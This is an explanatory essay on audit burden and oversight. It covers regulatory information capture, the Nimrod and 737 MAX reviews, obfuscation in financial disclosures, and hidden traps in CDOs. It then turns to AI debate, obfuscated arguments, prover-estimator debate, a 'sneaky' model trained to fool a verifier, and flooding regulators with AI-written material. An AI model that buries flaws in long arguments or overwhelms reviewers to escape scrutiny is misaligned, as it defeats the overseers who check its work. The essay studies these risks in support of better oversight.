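The best-developed theory of audit burden comes from American administrative law. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how federal agencies make rules. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final version. Information capture occurs when someone gains control of the result through communications that take far more work to process than their message requires. They can succeed without persuading anyone, because the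 others can no longer keep up.

Wagner traces the problem to "filter failure", a term she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. Most people keep a message short so that it gets across, and courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs. People who send comments to an agency have no comparable incentive or limit. They produce the pages, but the agency and the other participants have to read them. EPA staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing comments on one hazardous waste rule, the equivalent of 40 people working full time.

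Several legal doctrines, each reasonable alone, reward people for sending more:

- The agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court can send a rule back if the agency ignored a significant one.
- A party can generally sue only over points it raised during the comment period, so its lawyers raise every point they might ever need.
- Courts tend to disregard vague comments, so each point comes with detail and documents.
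- Some judges examine a rule very closely and others defer to the agency. The agency cannot predict which it will get, so it prepares for the strictest.

The law tells agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. But Wagner found no case of a court rejecting a rule because its explanation was too long or hard to follow, though courts have rejected rules for explaining too little. A long rule may help the agency by wearing out opponents and discouraging judges from looking closely.

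Another doctrine moves the real bargaining out of public view. An agency that substantially changes its proposal after the comment period may have to start again, so it tries to settle the difficult questions before it publishes anything. It consults the firms that know the technology and are most likely to sue, and it doesn't have to record those early conversations.

Information capture can happen even when the agency and the firms are honest, because each is responding sensibly to the rules on litigation. Older theories of regulatory capture involve officials who hope for a job in industry or politicians who want donations. As the paperwork grows, public interest groups face higher costs and smaller rewards, since donors rarely get excited about the details of a valve standard. Some groups drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were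 weak.

Some participants deliberately flood agencies with information. Wagner quotes a 1978 book by the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, which advises firms that must hand over a damaging fact to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". The theory predicts similar results whether or not the flooding is deliberate, so a one-sided outcome doesn't show whether anyone planned it.

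### Evidence from environmental rules

Wagner's main example is a rule from the 1990s on toxic vapour from storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. It required most tanks to have tightly sealed lids. The EPA could have required electronic monitors or regular checks with a gas detector to find worn seals, but it required only that an employee look at the seal once a year. A company that finds a leak has 45 days to fix it and can give itself two 30-day extensions. It keeps the inspection records on site and doesn't send them to the regulator.

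The proposal, which also covered other equipment, was 187 pages long. The final rule and its explanation were 223 pages and more than 195,000 words. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tank section, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The EPA had to deal with more than 100 disputed issues by a legal deadline. The final rule doesn't explain why the inspections are so lenient or suggest that anyone objected.

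Wagner infers that the public interest groups could not keep track of every issue, but she also suggests that the EPA may have deferred to the industry's technical knowledge, or given way on inspections to win agreement on something else. The case shows how a weak provision can pass unnoticed in a very long rule, but it does not prove that the length was responsible.

Studies of larger groups of rules found that participation was uneven. A preliminary study by Wagner and two colleagues covered EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants.

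| Measure | Industry | Public interest groups | State and local regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 153 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Share of all comments | More than 76% | About 5%, together with state and local regulators | See previous column |

By the article's figures, industry had about 220 times as many early contacts as public interest groups, though its text puts the ratio at more than 700. After the comment period, the EPA made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. In Cary Coglianese's separate study of hazardous waste rules, businesses took part in 96% of the rules and national environmental groups in 44%.

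These figures fit the theory, but simpler explanations fit them too. Industry has more money and more at stake in each rule, so it would probably dominate even if every document were ten pages long. Some of the weakening changes may have corrected real mistakes about how plants work. A better test would be to compare rules with similar stakes but different lengths and see whether public interest groups drop out of the longer ones.

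Wagner also discusses Steven Croley's rival view that agencies can correct for one-sided information because opponents will challenge it. Croley's case studies support this, but they involve prominent rules that public interest groups had pushed for. An obscure technical rule may have no opponent to challenge the information. Wagner accepts that information capture doesn't affect every rule, and expects it mainly where the subject is technical and the public isn't watching.

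### Page limits and other reforms

Wagner's simplest proposal is to limit the length of comments, as appeal courts limit briefs, and to require commenters to verify their data. One trade association's experience suggests that a length limit would remove a lot of padding. Its comments and the EPA's proposals together filled about a foot and a half of shelf. When it went to court, it had to cut its case to 100 pages, and it later conceded that "we were just whining" on many of the points it had dropped.

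A page limit can backfire if it pushes necessary detail into appendices or leaves it out. It also does nothing about scattered facts. Wagner therefore adds several other reforms:

- Courts would defer to an agency when all sides had taken part, and look harder when a group with a real interest could not afford to.
- Courts would send back rules whose explanations an environmental lawyer could not understand after a few hours.
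- Agencies would record every contact with outside groups, including those before the proposal.
- Government advocates, subsidies or prizes would help to represent people who would otherwise be absent.
- Firms that stand to gain from a stricter rule would have a reason to search the record for their competitors' loopholes.
- A small team of agency experts would draft an initial policy without hearing from any interest group.

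*Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Learner, 2011) is a reply by Howard Learner, who runs an environmental law organisation in Chicago. He agrees that the overload is real and keeps people from taking part. He thinks the first remedy should be better management, because trial judges already narrow disputes and limit the exchange of documents, and agency staff could learn to do the same. He also objects to treating the agency as an umpire between two sides, one of which is absent, because he sees its job as protecting the public regardless of who comments.

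Learner rejects the isolated drafting team outright because, he argues, no policy expert is truly neutral and secrecy would make the team unaccountable. He expects changes to judicial review to take many years and asks how a court would measure imbalance. He is more hopeful about paying for representation, which Michigan and Wisconsin already do in cases about electricity and gas prices. He adds that public interest groups can find allies in business, such as the makers of pollution controls who have supported stricter limits on mercury from coal plants.

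Learner is too optimistic in saying that the internet has narrowed the gap between rich and poor participants by making company filings free and quick to obtain. Someone still has to read the filings, and easier access can leave a small group with more to read than before.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design changes made decades earlier had created the danger, and the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

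*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of an official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, into the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Three organisations worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and each failed in a different way.

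| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| Ministry of Defence project team | Customer, and author of the third phase | Did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fatal fire hazard "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Approved the work without reading any of the reports |

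The fatal hazard, H73, was among those BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. Everyone involved tended to assume that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how length and outsourcing contributed to failures of this kind. Military safety cases in general were long, repetitive and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants sometimes padded them to justify an invoice or give the report a "thud factor". Many had little practical knowledge of the equipment. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in preparing it, and few knew it existed.

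Length was probably not the main cause. A reviewer who never opens the reports will miss the flaw however long they are, although people are more likely to read short ones. The missing summary may have mattered more. The customer would have known the work was unfinished if the first page had given the share of hazards still open. BAE Systems withheld that figure, so the failure also involved ordinary concealment.

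Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to show that the equipment was safe. Each aircraft type would have one case and one register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write the case themselves, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted the case to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

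A shorter safety case is easier to check only if the reader can still find the evidence. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, suggested as a compromise that the safety case list the methods used and where to find the details. Haddon-Cave is also wary of replacing text with diagrams. He has seen charts of safety arguments that were yards long, and warns that a complicated chart can reassure people without improving the argument.

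### Certification papers for the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, played a central part in both crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and after the crashes it asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA and aviation authorities around the world, to examine the certification. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

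The panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. According to American Machinist's *FAA Under Fire for 737 MAX Certification Process*, it concluded that "extensive and fragmented documentation" and the lack of a unified analysis made it hard to assess whether Boeing had shown full compliance. As with the 20 reviewers who each read a different part of the file, someone may have checked every document, but the danger depended on how the software, the sensor that triggered it and the pilots' likely response interacted.

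Better paperwork alone might not have been enough. The panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system, PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The panel did not consider delegation unsafe in itself, according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel's findings don't separate the effects of fragmented documents, missing information and too few experts, and each problem would have made the others worse. For example, a reviewer who understands the system can sometimes notice that information is missing, but only if the documents describe the system as a whole.

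### Does complexity mean concealment?

Companies' annual reports offer a way to test for motive, because researchers can compare thousands of them with the companies' results. In *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, Feng Li (2008) measured the length of American annual reports and their score on the Fog index, which is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

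A report that averages 20 words per sentence, with 15% long words, scores 14. One that averages 30 words per sentence, with 20% long words, scores 20 and is much harder to read. Li found that companies with lower earnings published longer reports with higher scores. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports were more likely to stay profitable.

This is consistent with managers using difficult prose to hide bad news, but Robert Bloomfield, in a discussion published alongside Li's paper, pointed out that bad news may simply take more explaining. A company with steady profits has little to add to the figures, whereas one that has closed a factory must describe the closure, its cost and what happens next.

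Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2014) argued that the Fog index suits business writing poorly because it counts familiar words such as "company" as difficult. They proposed using the report's file size instead, which better predicts investors' uncertainty but is even weaker evidence of motive. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that new accounting and disclosure requirements explained most of the growth in annual reports between 1996 and 2013. The law therefore produced much of their length, as it did with comments to the EPA.

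Brian Bushee, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor (2018) tried to separate the complexity a subject requires from obfuscation in conference calls between managers and financial analysts. They used the analysts' language to estimate how much complexity the subject required, and treated the rest of the managers' complexity as possible obfuscation. The required complexity was associated with smaller gaps in knowledge between investors, and the rest with larger gaps. So both the subject and obfuscation partly explain complex language, and a single readability score mixes the two.

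A difficult document is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it gives an auditor good reason to ask for a clearer one. Asking makes sense whether or not the company is honest, because an honest company can usually explain itself and an auditor should not approve a claim they cannot verify.

### AI safety documents

AI companies publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A system card reports how a particular model performed in tests. System cards have grown quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, has 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card from three months earlier. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has about 240.

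Page counts alone don't show that system cards have become harder to check. At three minutes a page, a 240-page card takes about 12 hours to read, which is a lot for a journalist on the day of a release but not for a regulator. The paperwork for an aircraft is far longer. Some of the growth in system cards also comes from additional tests, which outsiders have asked for.

Facts scattered across documents are a more serious problem. Suppose a company says that its model is below the danger threshold for helping to make biological weapons. To check this, a reviewer needs the definition of the threshold from the company's framework, the test results from the system card, and an account of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. That account may be in an appendix, in another organisation's report, or missing. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and someone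 who read only the results would not know.

Frameworks also change. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the security standard that it then applied to the model. Anthropic listed the change publicly. Otherwise, a reviewer would have had to compare the two versions line by line to find it.

The biggest obstacle for outside reviewers has been evidence missing from the documents. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it could run the model and read its reasoning, but it relied on the company's answers to a checklist for facts about how OpenAI had trained the model. A shorter system card would not have given METR independent evidence about the training. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

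More internal paperwork may not help either. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that regulation can lead organisations that use AI to add committees, policies and audits while losing practical control of their systems. A bank that uses AI to approve loans might divide responsibility among its technology, legal, compliance and data teams, while an outside supplier controls the model. Each team would have documents to show an auditor, but perhaps none would have the authority or technical access to stop the system. Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and offers no data. The Nimrod case fits part of it, since three organisations shared responsibility for the safety case and none made sure anyone had dealt with the fire hazard.

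A checkable system card would open with a page or two listing its main safety claims, where to find the evidence for each, which claims depend on the company's word, and how many known risks remain unresolved. Each new version would mark what changed. A company that has done the underlying work could add these features with little effort, and readers would easily notice if they were missing.

Regulators could also measure directly how hard a system card is to audit. They could plant a few known errors in a copy, some that reviewers could spot on a single page and others that they could find only by comparing several pages, and give reviewers a fixed time to find them. If reviewers found nine in ten of the single-page errors but only one in ten of the others, gathering related facts in one place would help much more than cutting pages. Reviewers who know that a document contains errors look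 harder than usual, so the test would probably overstate how many they catch in ordinary work.

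## When hiding a flaw is cheaper than finding it

An honest reviewer with every document and plenty of time can still miss a flaw if finding it takes too much computation. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 takes a minute with pen and paper, but recovering those two numbers from their product, 39,888,977, takes hundreds of trial divisions. If the product had 1,000 digits, no known method would find its factors on an ordinary computer in any plausible time, though anyone given the factors could confirm them at once.

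A dishonest submitter has the advantage when a flaw is easy to create but hard to find. Confirming a flaw can still be easy once someone has pointed it out, so some remedies have an opponent search for flaws. Others require the submitter to supply something that is easy to check.

### Bad loans in public view

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed how a seller of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) could exploit this gap. A CDO gives buyers a claim on the payments from a pool of loans, such as mortgages.

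The seller usually knows more about the loans than the buyers do. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain the trouble this causes. If a good car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless "lemon", a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell, which leaves only lemons on the market.

A CDO can reduce this problem. A shorter article with the same title describes a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million of payments and keeps the rest. If buyers don't know whether the default rate is 10% or 15%, their estimate of the whole pool's average value could be off by $5 million. But the first $80 million is safe unless more than 20 borrowers default, so if defaults are independent, its average value differs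 by only about $150,000 between the two rates.

This protection can fail when a bank sells many CDOs, because the bank decides which loans go into each one. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a seller with 1,000 products and 1,000 classes of mortgage. Suppose each class contains 100 similar loans, and each product holds 100 loans from 100 different classes. Ordinary loans default half the time, as in the paper's simplified model. A product pays in full if at most 65 of its loans default, and pays nothing otherwise. The seller knows that every loan in 40 of the classes will default.

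| What the seller does | Products that fail, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Has no bad classes | About 1 |
| Spreads the loans from 40 bad classes evenly | About 3 |
| Packs all those loans into 100 of the products | About 89 |

The last two rows involve the same number of bad loans. Packing them together works because ordinary defaults mostly balance out, so the total in one product is rarely far from 50. Forty certain defaults raise the average to 70, which pushes most of the packed products over the limit. The paper's 2009 version compares this to swinging an election. If 1,000 of a million voters vote together and the rest toss coins, the 1,000 win about 84% of the time.

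### The planted dense subgraph problem

Suppose every product is public, so buyers can see which classes it draws on. They can represent the market as a graph, with a dot for each class, a dot for each product, and a line wherever a product holds a loan from a class. Packing the bad loans together creates a dense subgraph, a group of classes and products with many more lines between them than chance would produce. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell which of two processes produced a given graph:

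- Random: each of M products picks D of the N classes at random.
- Rigged: m of the products take d of their D loans from a hidden set of n classes, and the other choices are random.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of classes. But there are more than 10⁷¹ ways to choose 40 classes from 1,000, so real buyers need a shortcut. In the example above, a program that compares every pair of products would quickly find the packed ones, because two packed products share at least 40 classes, while two honest products share about 10 by chance.

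Arora and colleagues surveyed the known fast methods and found that a rigged graph can escape them only if, among other conditions,

(md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N

In the example, the left side is 16 million and the right side is 10,000. A trap must be far fainter than this one to stay hidden, so hidden traps mainly threaten very large markets, where even a faint trap can cost a lot.

For their main result, the researchers assume without proof that no algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of graph in polynomial time when a trap is faint enough. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Other researchers had already proposed a similar assumption as a basis for encryption.

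If the assumption holds, a rigged set of CDOs can be worse for buyers than no CDOs at all. Suppose bad classes would cost buyers an amount *n* if they bought the loans directly. For the all-or-nothing products described above, and leaving out constants, the cost becomes

- n × N/(M√D) if the seller assigns loans at random
- n × √(N/M) if the seller plants a hidden trap

With four times as many classes as CDOs and 400 loans in each CDO, honest CDOs cut the buyers' loss from n to 0.2n and rigged ones raise it to 2n, but the buyers can't tell which kind they have.

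### The cost to honest sellers

A car dealer can offer a warranty, but a seller who assigned loans at random has no known simple way to prove that the graph contains no trap, so buyers have to allow for one. Arora and colleagues estimate what this costs a seller who needs cash and so values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. In their example, one class in ten is bad, but buyers know only that the share is between zero and two in ten.

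| How the seller sells the loans | Seller's loss, as a share of what the loans would be worth with no bad classes |
|---|---|
| Directly | 6.23% |
| In one CDO | 1% |
| In many CDOs, to buyers who can rule out a trap | 2.34% |
| In many CDOs, to buyers who cannot | 8.54% |

Selling nothing would cost 9%, so the seller gains almost nothing from trading in the last case. The last two figures depend on value ranges that the researchers chose for illustration.

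If some good classes default as often as bad ones, buyers may be unable to find the trap even after they know which loans failed. A better remedy than waiting for losses is to let a trusted public authority supply the random numbers that assign loans to products. Like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, this takes the choice away from the party that could abuse it, so nobody has to detect the abuse afterwards. It is harder to apply when a seller has legitimate reasons to group loans in a certain way.

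### Does this apply to real markets?

The hardness assumption could be wrong. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the shorter article, notes that the assumption is less standard than the conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). A faster algorithm for finding dense subgraphs would shrink the traps that a seller could hide.

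Keith Irwin, commenting on the CITP post, objected that the researchers had not calculated how long detection would take for CDOs of realistic size. Buyers might also manage with an approximate answer. Barak, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that they had not studied the products on the market thoroughly. He replied that their assumption concerns typical cases and not just the worst ones, and that real markets are more complicated than the model, which should make detection harder. Added complexity does make detection harder for a method meant to work in every market, but a particular market may contain clues that the model leaves out, such as a seller's past record or a suspicious class of loans.

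The loss also depends on the kind of product. Payments from most CDOs fall gradually as defaults rise, rather than dropping to zero at a set limit. For these CDOs, the paper's formulas, with the same numbers as before, give a cost of about 0.01n for honest products and 0.1n for rigged ones. Rigging still makes the loss ten times larger, but buyers remain better off than if they had bought the loans directly.

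The paper also gives no evidence that any bank planted such a trap before the 2008 financial crisis. Testing for this would be difficult because banks' trades were not public. The result is best read as showing that, if the paper's assumption holds, full disclosure does not guarantee that a buyer, rating agency or regulator can find what a seller has hidden.

### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

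In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge then has to settle only one narrow point. For example, one system might write a large change to a program, and the other might claim that a function in it gives the wrong result. The dispute could narrow to which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code. If each claim splits into two smaller ones, 20 rounds can narrow an argument with a million steps to a single step.

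This works only if the opponent can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions. They found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion because a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

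Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large for the debaters to factor. A quick mathematical test shows that it has smaller factors, without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this claim into two subclaims, that no prime factors lie below some number X and that none lie above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, almost every piece the judge looks at will contain no factors, as the dishonest debater said.

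Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain why finding the factors is unusually hard. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no clear way to tell them from honest ones.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One honest physics argument reached around 30 steps before half of it was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, and all of them must hold, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. At 96% per step, this falls to 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore say that a sound argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest critic says of a bad one.

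Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument that is either short enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to survive several flaws. A long argument that depends on every step is neither. Random checks are likely to miss its flaw, much as a reviewer who samples pages misses one scattered across a long file. The evidence comes from a small set of human debates, so it shows that people can build such long arguments but not how often AI systems would.

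### Debate without locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator says how likely each possible answer is.
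2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that support it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns a small reward when its answer agrees with the estimator's opening probabilities. After that, it gains points for correctly saying which way the estimator was wrong and loses points for getting the direction wrong. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each round's score depends on how far the estimator's earlier probability is from what its new probabilities imply or, in the last round, from the person's verdict.

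Suppose a false claim rests on four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can mark the main claim as false and give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, with exactly one of them false. If the prover bets that 75% is too low for one of the subclaims, it gains 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 points one time in four. Its average gain is zero, so it can't profit from hiding a flaw that neither system can find.

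Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can limit the prover's average gains in this way without needing vastly more computation than the prover. But the bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that such an estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to rely on training to find a similar strategy.

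### Why the argument must be stable

The new rules make things harder for honest provers. Suppose all four subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.25 on each subclaim, so the prover can win only 0.25 by challenging one. If the error shrinks by this factor in each of five rounds, it ends up less than a thousandth of its original size.

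The protocol compensates by making later rounds worth more, but this works only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 8 of 12 did. Overturning two of those eight would remove the majority, so a critic who picks the two at random needs only a one-in-four doubt about each favourable study to defeat the claim. This argument therefore has ρ = 4. A proof with 12 essential steps has ρ = 12, because a mistake in any one step is enough to defeat it. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000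 debates for the drug claim and 250,000 for the proof.

If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects its answer, even though both systems may know that the answer is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because instability doesn't help a false argument pass. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are honest or dishonest, so it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling the two apart.

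An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. According to the paper, three of its authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, is still purely theoretical and does not establish how to train language models with the protocol. Earlier experiments with other forms of debate gave some encouraging results, but they did not test these rules. The last step of the protocol also depends on human judgement, and the protocol has no defence against mistakes that people make consistently.

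### Training models to be easier to check

Another approach is to train the submitter to produce work that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions in two roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

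The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People with limited time, who had played no part in the training, also became better at judging the helpful solutions. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training had also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

The helpful model wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Training only for right answers made solutions harder for people to check. A developer may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy if a missed error would be serious. However, Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because they knew the correct answers, and developers often don't have them for the work they most need to check.

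### Long proofs that are cheap to check

A proof with thousands of essential steps is poorly suited to prover-estimator debate because it is about the least stable argument possible. But it can be easy to check if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to guess where a mistake might be.

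One example is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved it in October 2026, and OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the ordinary written proof. A mathematician can run the Lean version to check whether the argument is valid instead of checking each step by hand. A long submission is therefore not necessarily hard to check. The effort depends on whether the submitter has written every step in a form that a simple program can test, and in Lean the submitter does most of the work of putting the steps in that form.

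Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would remove many of the unstable arguments from debate. It would not help with a chain of fragile claims about the world, such as predictions about how a model will behave after release, because nobody can derive those claims from axioms.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a company has to prove that an insulin pump never exceeds its dose limit, and writes the requirement as "the limit minus the dose is at least zero". If the company uses Lean's natural numbers, which can't be negative, 5 − 8 equals 0. The statement is then true of every pump, including one that delivers ten times the limit, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Even with a better statement, the proof would cover only a mathematical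 description of the pump, and the real device might behave differently.

A reviewer of a Lean proof should therefore spend most of their time on the final statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the submitter added. For a well-known conjecture, this material may be a few pages built on definitions that many mathematicians already use. For a new safety claim, the submitter may have written all the definitions, and if they run to thousands of lines, the reviewer must again search a long document for a flaw.

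## Can audit burden be used as a weapon against oversight?

A company could try to escape scrutiny by giving a regulator more material than it can check. Language models make this cheaper, because they can write a thousand pages in minutes. The tactic works only if four things are true:

1. Reviewers have limited time, and an agency can add more only slowly.
2. A submitter can make a file harder to check more cheaply than a reviewer can make it easier.
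3. Approval goes ahead even if the reviewer has not understood the file.
4. The extra material hides something that would have changed the decision.

An overloaded agency that can make applicants wait has a backlog, but it still examines every application before approving it. Extra pages that conceal no danger only waste the agency's time.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes an agency that receives V submissions a year, each of which takes L hours to review properly. The agency keeps up as long as V × L is no more than C, the hours its reviewers have. If the load starts at W hours and grows by a fraction g each year while C stays the same, it overtakes capacity after

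t = ln(C/W) / ln(1 + g)

years. An agency that starts with twice the hours it needs, and whose load grows by 30% a year, has 2.6 years. Doubling its staff gives it another 2.6. Adding a fixed number of reviewers every year postpones the date further but doesn't remove it.

An agency's workload can grow faster than its capacity to handle it. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023, according to Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. They also report that nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42% of those registered in the US, were overdue for inspection in 2024.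 That backlog dates from the pandemic, so agencies can fall behind even when AI hasn't added to their workload.

However, regulated firms can pay for their own reviews. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from fees and charges about $318 an hour for professional time. At that rate, the 20 working days needed to read a 2,000-page file would cost the applicant about $51,000. Fees like this weaken the claim that review capacity can't grow, though they help only if the agency can hire qualified people.

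### Evidence from public services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for places where AI has already overloaded reviewers. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

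They searched 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, using a language model to suggest services and gather evidence. Of 2,288 candidates, they kept those that met three conditions:

- AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit.
- Official statements or other good sources showed that the pattern of requests had changed.
- An official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

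This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, all of which a person had checked. Requests became only more complex in 34 cases, only more numerous in 8, and both in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In 87% of the 84 cases, people had used a language model to write the text and then filed it themselves.

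The data cannot prove that AI caused the surges. Demand for public services also depends on the economy and policy changes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Only 25 cases include figures over time. The dataset includes only cases where somebody blamed AI. Officials notice machine-written prose more easily than a few extra forms, so the dataset may overstate the share of cases that involve complexity. It probably also omits many real cases where nobody suspected AI.

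The damage so far has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but no collapsed services. Agencies also had simple defences. For example, authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches, and Japan blocked some internet addresses.

### What carries over to regulated firms

Most of these requests came from people who wanted a benefit, a refund or an answer. A few known companies build the most advanced AI models, so the number of files they submit can't grow in the same way. Easier writing also makes each submission longer and more complicated, and that finding does apply to these companies. A regulator can also fine a company or charge it for review time, whereas many countries forbid fees for welfare applications.

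A company that needs approval has a strong reason to be clear. NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work on its application to certify a reactor design, and the review produced about 4,000 requests for more information. Dave and colleagues explain that part of the trouble was that the design kept changing during the review. Asking a question takes a regulator little time or money, but answering it can take the applicant a great deal of both, so the applicant doesn't always have the advantage.

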